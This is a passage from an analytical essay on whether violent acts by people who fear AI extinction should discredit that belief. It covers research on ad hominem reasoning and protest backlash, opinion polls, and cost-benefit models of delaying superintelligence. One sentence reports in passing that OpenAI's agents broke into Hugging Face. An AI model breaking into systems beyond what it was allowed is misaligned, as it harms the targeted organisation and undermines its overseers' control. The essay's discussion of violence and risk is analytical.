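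Nobody appears to have done this. The CSIS dataset ends in July 2025, before the attacks on AI companies and councillors, and it counts attacks but not the peaceful members of each movement. The later CSIS study found no organisation behind the two April attacks and no copycat campaign. The extinction thesis has one alleged attacker, and a single case is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 cases in the same period. The choice of period adds to the uncertainty, because the record looks like a wave of violence if the count starts in April 2026 but shows one firebomb in a quarter of a century if it starts in 2000.

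GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a survey that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the closest thing the critics have to evidence, but it concerns fear of technology in general, including fear of losing a job or being watched. Supporting violence is also very different from committing it.

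Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* shows that many more people approve of political violence than are willing to commit it. Among 8,620 people surveyed in 2022, between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on how strongly they identified with the party, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims, compared with about 25% to 27% of Democrats. Yet fewer than 3% of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone themselves, and the parties did not differ significantly on that question. Polls may also overstate support for violence. When researchers at Ohio State University used AI to ask people follow-up questions, far fewer endorsed violence than in ordinary polls, according to IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025).

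The same method could test the critics' claim fairly cheaply. Wintemute, Velasquez, Shev and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, have already used it to link racism, antisemitism and five other forms of hatred to support for violence. If researchers added a question about extinction by AI to a survey as large as Pear's, and Politico's 17% is right, about 1,500 respondents would call it almost certain. Researchers could then compare their willingness to use violence with that of people who think there is no danger.

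A comparison of doomers with their opponents would still be hard to interpret. People who want AI companies to carry on are getting most of what they want, so they have little reason to attack anyone. If governments banned the most powerful systems, some of the angry people would be among the doomers' opponents.

Even if doomers clearly behaved worse than other people, the reason might be the kind of person who joins. City Journal, a conservative magazine, describes the Stop AI co-founder as a disaffected young man, fixated on violence, who found a moral rationale in the movement. If he would have found another rationale elsewhere, the belief affected only his choice of targets. To learn whether the belief itself makes people behave worse, researchers would have to follow people from before they adopted it and compare them with similar people who never did.

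## How followers' conduct changes what the public believes

Even if doomers are no more violent than anyone else, people hear about the violent ones. The firebomb at Altman's gate is hardly any evidence about what advanced AI would do, but it may have changed how many people believe the extinction thesis. We can use probability to work out how much bad conduct should discredit an idea, but we need experiments to find out how much it does. Psychologists have run a fair number, though on cars, politicians and protest groups instead of AI.

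### Hitler's opinion of a policy

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that something is bad because Hitler was for it. In their Bayesian version, a listener starts with some probability that a policy is good. She then considers how likely Hitler would have been to favour it if it were good, and how likely if it were bad. With G for "the policy is good" and H for "Hitler favoured it", Bayes' theorem gives

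P(G | H) = P(H | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(H | G) × P(G) + P(H | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose someone thinks a policy has a 50% chance of being good, and that Hitler favoured 20% of good policies and 60% of bad ones. Learning that he supported the policy should lower her estimate to 25%. If the policy is a motorway plan, and she thinks he was equally likely to support good and bad ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his support should not change her estimate.

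In the first two of the three experiments, participants stated their own probabilities, and the researchers calculated how convincing each person should find the argument. In the third, the researchers supplied the probabilities as frequencies. People's ratings matched the calculations well, so they weren't simply rejecting everything associated with Hitler.

Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, repeated the exercise with living politicians. In the summer of 2015, 252 American voters, more than half of them Democrats, read short dialogues in which one speaker had no idea whether an unnamed policy was good and the other said that a presidential candidate had publicly supported or attacked it. From an assumed starting point of 50%, Donald Trump's support lowered the average belief that the policy was good to 31%, and his opposition raised it to 64%. Bernie Sanders's support raised it to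 65%, and his opposition lowered it to 37%. The voters treated Trump's support as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.46. The Bayesian model accounted for 82% of the variation in the average answers, but only 46% of the variation between individuals when a candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it.

The model took its inputs from the participants, so a good fit shows that they reasoned consistently from their own assumptions, not that they were right. They assumed, strangely, that a person who was neither trustworthy nor expert would support a good policy 18% of the time and a bad one 71% of the time. Piovarchy warned against this mistake of treating a useless judge as reliably wrong. The participants even expected untrustworthy experts to be wrong less consistently, supporting good policies 35% of the time and bad ones 60%, although being consistently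 wrong takes knowledge.

The voters have a partial excuse, because whether a policy is good depends on values, as in Piovarchy's example of Trump's choice of judge. That might excuse a person who grows suspicious of a ban on AI because of who wants it, but it doesn't excuse doubting the extinction thesis for the same reason, because the thesis is a prediction about machines.

### Discounting a witness

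In those studies the audience learned only what a disliked person thought. More often, someone has already made a claim and a critic then attacks that person's character. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, gave 32 psychology students in London 16 short dialogues each. In one, a man has heard somebody claim that Ford cars drive better, and a friend tells him that this person doesn't know the first thing about cars. The students rated how convinced the man should now be, and later how convinced he had been at first. Across all the dialogues, the average rating of the listener's belief fell from 50% before the attack to 37% after it. When the listener had strongly believed the claim, it fell from 71% to 52%.

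Whether the attack alleged ignorance, self-interest or hypocrisy made little difference. The results for these attacks also didn't clearly differ from those for a control that theorists consider legitimate, in which a scientist vouches for her own integrity and the critic says she has twice been caught tampering with results. That suggests people don't discount personal attacks just because they are classed as fallacies in textbooks. But with so few students and one example of each type, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

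The researchers explained the results with a simple model. A reliable source tends to say what is true, while an unreliable one is no more accurate than a coin toss. The listener starts out 99% sure that the source is reliable, and the attack lowers this to 50%. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the eight averages, but the researchers had adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to fit them, which makes the close fit less impressive.

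Two of their examples show that an attack on a speaker should weaken belief most when the listener has no other grounds for it. A man with no opinion about a company becomes 99.5% sure that it is a good investment when its owner recommends it. When he learns that she is a sociopath, his confidence drops to 75%. A smoker who is already 80% sure, on other grounds, that she should quit becomes 99.9% sure on her doctor's advice. When she learns that the doctor smokes too, her confidence drops only to 92%.

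In this model, as with the paid alarmist described earlier, belief never drops below its level before the source spoke. Madsen's voters did end up believing less than they had at the start, because they assumed that bad sources are usually wrong.

The model also limits how far a distrusted speaker can raise a listener's belief. If a listener gives the extinction thesis a 10% chance, can't check the arguments herself, and thinks a speaker is 90% likely to be reliable, even his strongest argument can raise her to 68% at most. If a scandal cuts that trust to 60%, the maximum falls to 31%. The limit disappears once she can check the argument herself. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, ran two experiments in which people did combine an argument's strength and its source's reliability multiplicatively, as in the model.

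Real audiences may discount claims over bad conduct more than the model allows. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* describes two experiments on claims made by scientists. Accusing a scientist of past misconduct or a conflict of interest damaged the claim as much as attacking the research behind it, which the researchers had not predicted. The second experiment found the same in a sample much closer to the American population. Giving the two attacks equal weight is hard to defend, because a scientist who once cheated may still have done this study properly, whereas a fatally flawed study gives the claim no support.

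Telling people to disregard the attack probably won't work either. Judges sometimes instruct jurors to ignore a witness's bad character. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) tested everyday arguments instead of trials, but concluded that people are so sensitive to what seems relevant that they are very unlikely to ignore it in court. A doomer who answers a news story about the Zizians by explaining the ad hominem fallacy will probably change few minds.

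Trust also depends on the message. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* found that people think less of a source who tells them something they didn't expect. Someone who finds the extinction thesis absurd therefore already thinks less of the people who assert it before any of them commits a crime, and may take the crime as confirmation of that low opinion. Someone who finds the thesis plausible may read about the same crime and conclude only that one man was ill.

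### When activists put people off

Activists can put people off a cause without breaking any law. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people saw both feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant. Participants were less willing to spend time with a "typical" activist than with one who didn't fit the stereotype, and less inclined to adopt the behaviour a typical activist recommended. So a doomer who pickets an AI company may put some people off simply by looking like a protester.

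*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants learned of protests that were either moderate or extreme, meaning harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as vandalism or blocking a highway. Compared with moderate protest, extreme protest reduced support for the movement, and in five of the six experiments it also reduced support for the movement's central cause, largely regardless of participants' prior views. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less.

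Activists seem to misjudge how extreme tactics affect public support. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the work, reports that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed they would win the public over.

In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied outright violence, using a scenario in which anti-racist protesters confronted white nationalists. When the anti-racists used violence, people found them less reasonable and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. The white nationalists' own violence did little to lower their support, presumably because people already thought badly of them. An attack on the home of a man with a small child can surely win some sympathy for OpenAI, since violence raised support even for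 white nationalists.

### Why a violent fringe can also help

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, published by the same three researchers in 2022, seems to point the other way. It reports two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on the climate. People supported a moderate group more when they also learned of a radical group in the same movement. The radicals' tactics caused this, not their aims. The moderates looked less radical next to people who destroy property or hurt someone, although the description of the moderates hadn't changed.

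These findings are compatible because the experiments measured support for different things. The same firebombing could make people think worse of the movement and better of its mildest organisation, if they see the organisation as separate from the attacker. A newspaper reader may notice that PauseAI said the accused man had no role in the group, and think it sensible by comparison. Or she may think of both as "AI doomers", in which case the results on extreme protest are the better guide. Calling Hinton, PauseAI and an alleged arsonist all "doomers" makes the second outcome more likely.

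News coverage also matters. James Ozden, in a critique headed *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that everyone in such an experiment reads about the protest, whereas in real life radical protests usually get far more attention than moderate ones. Suppose 100,000 people hear about a peaceful march and it wins over 4% of them, gaining 4,000 supporters. A blockade that wins over only 1% but reaches a million people gains 10,000. If it instead repels 1%, it loses 10,000, and the extra coverage increases the loss. An experiment that only compares extreme protest with moderate protest can't distinguish these two cases, because the blockade does worse per reader than the march in both.

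Ozden's objection is strongest when a movement is unknown and its tactics are merely annoying. Feinberg and his colleagues themselves suggest that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and become moderate later. Advocates of the extinction thesis no longer need the publicity, and it is hard to believe that attempted murder, which prosecutors allege in the Altman case, would win them any useful support.

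These movement studies all measured support for groups and causes, not belief in a prediction. Such support is closer to the precaution claim and the trust claim than to the extinction thesis. A person could come to despise doomers and oppose everything they propose, yet still think that AI may cause human extinction.

### Opinion before and after April 2026

American opinion of AI was already poor before the attack on Altman's house. VietNamNet's *‘Lửa hận thù’ hóa bạo lực*, citing Fortune, reports that 26% of voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from the same month, which found that the share of Gen Z who felt excited about AI had dropped from 36% to 22%, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%.

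Immediately after the attack, many people on social media blamed doomers for it, according to VietNamNet. Others cheered, and Fortune (2026) quotes the comment "Finally some good news on my feed". People who post such reactions are a poor sample of the public.

By the autumn, worry about AI was widespread. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most Americans in Politico's September poll thought AI could destroy humanity. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) describes another poll with a similar result. In October, 64% of Americans polled by the AP-NORC Center said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But Americans don't necessarily want what the most worried doomers want. CBS News'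 *Will AI harm humans?* found that they would like to slow AI development but not stop it.

So the attack did not make the fear of extinction disreputable. But none of these polls can isolate its effect. Their questions differed, and between April and October OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which probably frightened more people than any pamphlet did. Belief might have risen further without the firebomb, or the publicity might have helped raise it.

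Even two identical polls a week apart might have missed the effect. Suppose three in ten Americans heard about the attack, and belief in the thesis fell by five percentage points among them. The national figure would fall by 1.5 points, but with 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone can produce a difference of more than four points. A better method would be to remind a random half of the respondents of the attack before asking everyone about the risk. A search found no such experiment and no polls about AI activists.

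### Being believed and judging fairly

For a movement that wants to be believed, the most useful of these findings is probably that a group with a damaged reputation gains little by arguing more forcefully to people who have to take its word. It can do better by publishing arguments and evidence that people with no ties to the movement can check. It also has reason to publicly distance itself from anyone violent, because moderates gain from the contrast only if the public can see it. Stop AI did this when it expelled its co-founder and warned the companies. None of the experiments above tested whether prompt condemnation restores trust.

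The 2022 result does not justify welcoming a violent fringe. The study measured what people said about a moderate group after reading a description. It did not account for the victims, the sympathy they would attract, or the police attention that peaceful members would get. Earlier activists also badly misjudged the effects of blocking roads, which is a reason to doubt activists who expect violence to help.

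A reader who wants to judge the thesis fairly should expect her first reaction to a crime to be too strong. One remedy is to write down her estimate of the risk before she reads about the crime, and then try to name a premise the crime made less likely. If she can't name one, she should keep her estimate unless she had relied on the culprit's word, in which case she should give up only the confidence his word had added.

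A reader should treat people she likes the same way. Madsen's voters knew nothing about the policy except that Sanders supported it, and on average they became 15 points more confident that it was good. If she discounts the alleged firebomber but lets a charming scientist on television move her that far without checking whether he knows the subject, she will overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on which scientist she happened to watch.

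## How likely extinction must be to justify costly precaution

To decide what she would give up to lower the risk of extinction, a reader needs to estimate both the risk and how much a given measure would reduce it. Opponents of drastic measures often say that the risk is too small to bother with, and doomers often reply that any chance of losing everyone is too large, but both leave out the second estimate.

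Economists and many philosophers would compare expected values. On this view, a precaution is worth taking if

reduction in the probability of extinction × loss from extinction > cost of the precaution.

### The price of a year's delay

Suppose governments could hold back the most powerful AI for one year, and 6 million people would die whom the AI would have saved in that year, perhaps by speeding up drug discovery. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of lives saved by the delay would therefore equal the number lost if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points.

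| Chance of extinction without the delay | Chance with the delay | Expected lives saved by the lower risk | Net of the 6 million forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −6 million |
| 50% | 49.95% | 4 million | −2 million |
| 10% | 9% | 80 million | +74 million |
| 1% | 0.9% | 8 million | +2 million |
| One in a million | 0 | 8,000 | about −6 million |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% should still oppose the delay if they think a year would change nothing, while someone who puts it at 1% should support the delay if they think a year of research would remove a tenth of that risk. The size of the risk matters only because it limits how much risk a delay can remove. On these figures, a one-year delay isn't justified if the risk is below 0.075%, even if it removes all of the risk. If there is only one chance in ten that the delay does any good, it has to remove at least 0.75 percentage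 points when it does.

The expected-value argument limits what the risk of extinction can justify, although the Dossier accused doomers of an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action. An act that doesn't change the probability of extinction gains nothing, however terrible extinction would be, and an act that raises the probability does harm in proportion to the stakes. Most moral views add limits that don't depend on expected value, such as a rule against murder.

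Counting lives ignores how many years each person loses. If the 6 million people who die because of the delay are mostly old and would each have gained ten years, the delay takes away 60 million years of life. If extinction takes 40 years from the average person, it takes away 320 billion in total, and the break-even point falls to about 0.02 percentage points. A cure for ageing would change these figures again.

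### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future births. If one future generation of 8 billion counts as much as the living, the loss doubles and the break-even point halves, to 0.0375 percentage points. If a hundred such generations count, it falls to about 0.00074 percentage points, or one chance in 135,000.

Philosophers disagree about whether to count the people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Longtermists do, and they think the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent so many good lives. Others think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist don't miss anything.

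Counting future people doesn't always strengthen the case for precaution. If the delay doesn't change the risk, it saves no one, even when a hundred future generations are counted. If it raises the risk by 0.01 percentage points, perhaps because a more careless developer takes the lead, the expected loss is 800,000 living people, or about 81 million people with those generations included.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to rely on this argument. They object that it implies humanity should reduce the risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which democratic governments can't act on. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even of 0.075 points illustrates this, because it was calculated without counting people not yet born.

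### Pascal's mugging

A common objection is that arguments about extinction multiply an absurdly small probability by an absurdly large loss. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky invented on a blog and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, turned into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) puts the offer at 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is even a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days. A person who maximises expected value should then hand over the wallet, but almost everyone thinks that Pascal shouldn't.

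Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Pascal would give the mugger perhaps one chance in a thousand of bringing back ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000 livres. If trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise doesn't make the deal better. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. These replies work fairly well against a stranger in an alley, who can name any number he likes. They help less against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who wants a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the minute chance that an everyday act affects it.

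The objection that this is a Pascal's mugging fails if the estimated chance of extinction is 10%. Nobody would call it a mugging if an engineer warned that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing. The objection also fails at 1%, because 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which matters even without counting future generations.

A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which governments would normally pay to prevent. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as a benchmark for cleaning up contaminated land. But an extinction risk this small can't justify the year's delay unless extinction would mean the loss of at least 6 trillion lives, 750 times the present population. At this level, the case for delay depends on counting future people who may never exist, and the comparison with the mugger starts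 to be fair.

Even a person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can face a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies a huge sacrifice. This is because she values a precaution by how much it reduces the risk, and the reduction may be tiny. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which saves eight people alive today in expectation. If she also counts ten million billion future people, it saves about 10 million in expectation, and by this reasoning she should accept 10 million deaths to carry it out.

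EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on causes such as AI safety is no more a Pascal's mugging than voting is. One voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but voters together certainly decide it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a donation because it is small. But it assumes that everyone's efforts together would change the outcome, and we don't know whether that is true of work on AI safety.

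Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that any certain good is worse than even a tiny chance of some large enough good. The view is hard to reject, and Hayden Wilkinson defended it in a 2022 paper with arguments roughly like this one. Someone who is certain to save one life could swap that for a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand. Each further swap again cuts the probability by a thousandth and multiplies the lives by a thousand. Every swap looks excellent, but after about 14,000 of them the chance of saving anybody is one in a million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse one of the swaps, and no particular swap seems like the one to refuse.

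One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which would exclude a one-in-a-million risk but not the 10% and 1% estimates. But the result depends on how people divide up the danger. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years is only about one in 365,000 on any given day, so someone who applied the threshold to each day separately would always ignore it.

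### Growth against survival

Economists have tried to weigh the extinction risk against what AI might give the survivors, mainly wealth and longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. He takes a year of life to be worth six times what a person consumes in a year, based on the values economists commonly put on an American life. Another year of AI is then worth having only if six times the yearly risk is less than 10%, so the break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

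Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up". At 2%, society should switch the AI off at once. At 1%, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility, or a risk aversion of 1), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, well-being can never exceed a fixed limit, however much people consume, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

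In his second model the risk comes all at once. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and Jones asks what chance of immediate extinction would be worth accepting in return. The answer is 35% if utility is nearly logarithmic, 4.9% if risk aversion is 2, and 1.9% if it is 3. Even infinite consumption raises the 4.9% figure only to 7.1%, because of the ceiling on utility from consumption. Longer lives make far more difference. If AI also halves the death rate, the limits rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer lives, and this benefit, like the danger, is measured in years of life.

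Jones mentions that his model omits two considerations that favour caution. It treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, though many people think the first is worse. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model, and in August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made the results for pauses wrong. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

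Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, they put the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction at 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, it is 45%. They prefer the cautious setting and conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

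The 0.28% figure depends heavily on an odd starting point. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and the numbers in their table fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. People would then already have over 99% of the well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so AI could make them almost no better off. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six. Using Jones's figure in the same formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

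### How much to spend

Even if somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, a government can pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the response to Covid-19, in which the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP over a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

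How much is worth spending depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In the main version of Jones's model, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Including one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

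Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen settings. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In his model, it is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1, because even the first dollar then costs more than it is worth. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3.

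The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, which Jones allows to vary from zero to nearly complete. No country has spent even 1% of its GDP on AI safety, so there is no record to learn from. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. His result still counts against the view that a 1% risk is too small to deserve much money.

### Bostrom's risky operation

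Bostrom has since written the best-known argument against long delays. Some opponents of AI compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that with everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

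(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't say that anyone should accept a 97% risk, since waiting may lower it. His next model has a formula for the best launch date, and it amounts to a simple rule: wait until the risk has fallen to

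(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is how fast safety research reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under the rule is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, while a starting risk of 5% is already low enough that the best launch date is today.

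Faster research lowers the acceptable risk but also shortens the wait. If research halves the risk every year, society should wait until it falls to 3.4%, which takes less than four years from 50%. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, waiting isn't worth the deaths in the meantime, and society should launch immediately, even at 50%. This model gives little support for a temporary pause to a doomer who thinks safety research is hopeless. In the model, only a permanent ban could make sense then, and only if the risk is above 97%.

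The 2.5% annual death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million, or 0.78% of the population. If the same rule uses 0.78%, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, society should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. The correction is smaller for longer delays because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age.

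Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, as does aversion to risk. Expecting a better quality of life after the system's release favours haste, as does giving extra weight to the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. He also expects safety research to go fastest when developers have a finished system to study. He therefore concludes that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

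Bostrom's largest omission is future generations, which he deliberately leaves for later work, counting only people alive now. Using an earlier and simpler model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should take larger risks. A selfish 80-year-old might well want to launch AGI soon, though her granddaughter would bear most of the loss if it went wrong.

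Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any policy. A critic in the discussion of the paper expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more complex view. Haggstrom, who is 58 and would rather not die in an AI apocalypse before he turns 65, reads the paper in *Full speed ahead* as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

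### Are the numbers too arbitrary to use?

Put side by side, the models don't look like measurements of the same thing.

| Model | Main assumptions | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth, nearly logarithmic utility | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | The same, and AI halves the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% |
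| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life expectancy instead of 40 | 97% |

Using these limits requires an estimate of the actual risk, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody has one fit for policy. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which differs enormously between experts. How much any particular measure would reduce the risk is even more uncertain, because it is the difference between two such guesses.

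They are right that a figure like 10% doesn't deserve the trust we give to an insurer's tables. But a government that refuses to name a number still has to decide. If it rejects the year's delay because of the 6 million lives, it is acting as if the delay would lower the risk by less than 0.075 percentage points. A break-even point can also be easier to use than an estimate, because people only have to judge whether the reduction is above or below it.

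Sometimes even that is too hard. In Jones's first model, the best policy changes from 40 years of AI to none when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, and no expert can tell those two risks apart. Averaging over the uncertainty only partly solves this. If a delay has an even chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point or doing nothing, the average reduction is half a point, well above the break-even point. But if the delay is as likely to raise the risk by one point as to lower it by one, the average is zero. So people who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about a delay, because some of them think it might backfire.

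It can even be unclear whether slowing technological progress would raise or lower the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes work in which faster progress lowers the total risk, or at least doesn't raise it, because safety also arrives sooner. That would be wrong if progress in safety takes time that nobody can shorten.

Given such uncertainty, it is probably best to look for evidence before committing to a launch date. In one of Bostrom's versions, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and developers test it repeatedly while they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Even crude tests improve the expected outcome, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

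### The precautionary principle

Some people think we shouldn't need probabilities when the worst outcome is bad enough. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proven it. Under the weak form, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Hardly anyone objects to this, and it is compatible with an expected-value calculation. It is enough to reject the argument that governments should do nothing about AI until someone proves it dangerous, but not to determine how much they should do.

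The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, sets out a stronger form of the precautionary principle. It says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and that those who want to carry out the activity should bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this rule would forbid building a superintelligence until its developers had shown that it was safe, which is roughly what many doomers want.

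The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids everything, because precautions carry risks of their own. A ban on a new drug may kill the patients it would have cured. A rule against anything that might cause a catastrophe forbids building an AI that might cause one, but it also forbids banning that AI if it might have stopped a terrible pandemic. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice the dangers of new things more readily than the dangers of going without them. He still supports a narrower principle against catastrophes that takes account of the downsides of the precautions.

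The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to save a core of the strong principle by saying when it applies. He borrowed from John Rawls the rule called maximin, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks it is reasonable to follow this rule if four conditions hold:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount those they have.
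- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they can't accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic threats, not mere fantasies.

The first condition probably holds for AI, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The third holds for nearly everyone, since few people would accept extinction. The fourth depends on the case for the extinction thesis, so anyone applying Gardiner's rule still has to assess that case.

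The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy 30-year-old with a comfortable life may care little about what a superintelligence could add, but Bostrom's dying patient cares about almost nothing else. Caution also has to guarantee a tolerable outcome, and a world without superintelligence may not provide one. If a nuclear war or an engineered virus could kill everyone during the delay, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

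Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) relies instead on proportionality, which it divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify stopping AI, then stopping AI must not lead to catastrophe by an equally plausible route. This answers Sunstein, because a version that forbids every option is inconsistent and must be replaced by one that requires stronger evidence or more serious harm. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two equally effective precautions.

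Steel's version doesn't require exact probabilities, but it does require people to apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of AI and the harms of precaution. A campaigner can't count every imaginable failure of AI while demanding proof that a ban would cause harm, and an AI company can't do the reverse. Someone who wants a permanent ban also has to explain why a shorter delay or compulsory testing wouldn't protect people just as well while doing less harm.

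## Which drastic measures the risk would justify

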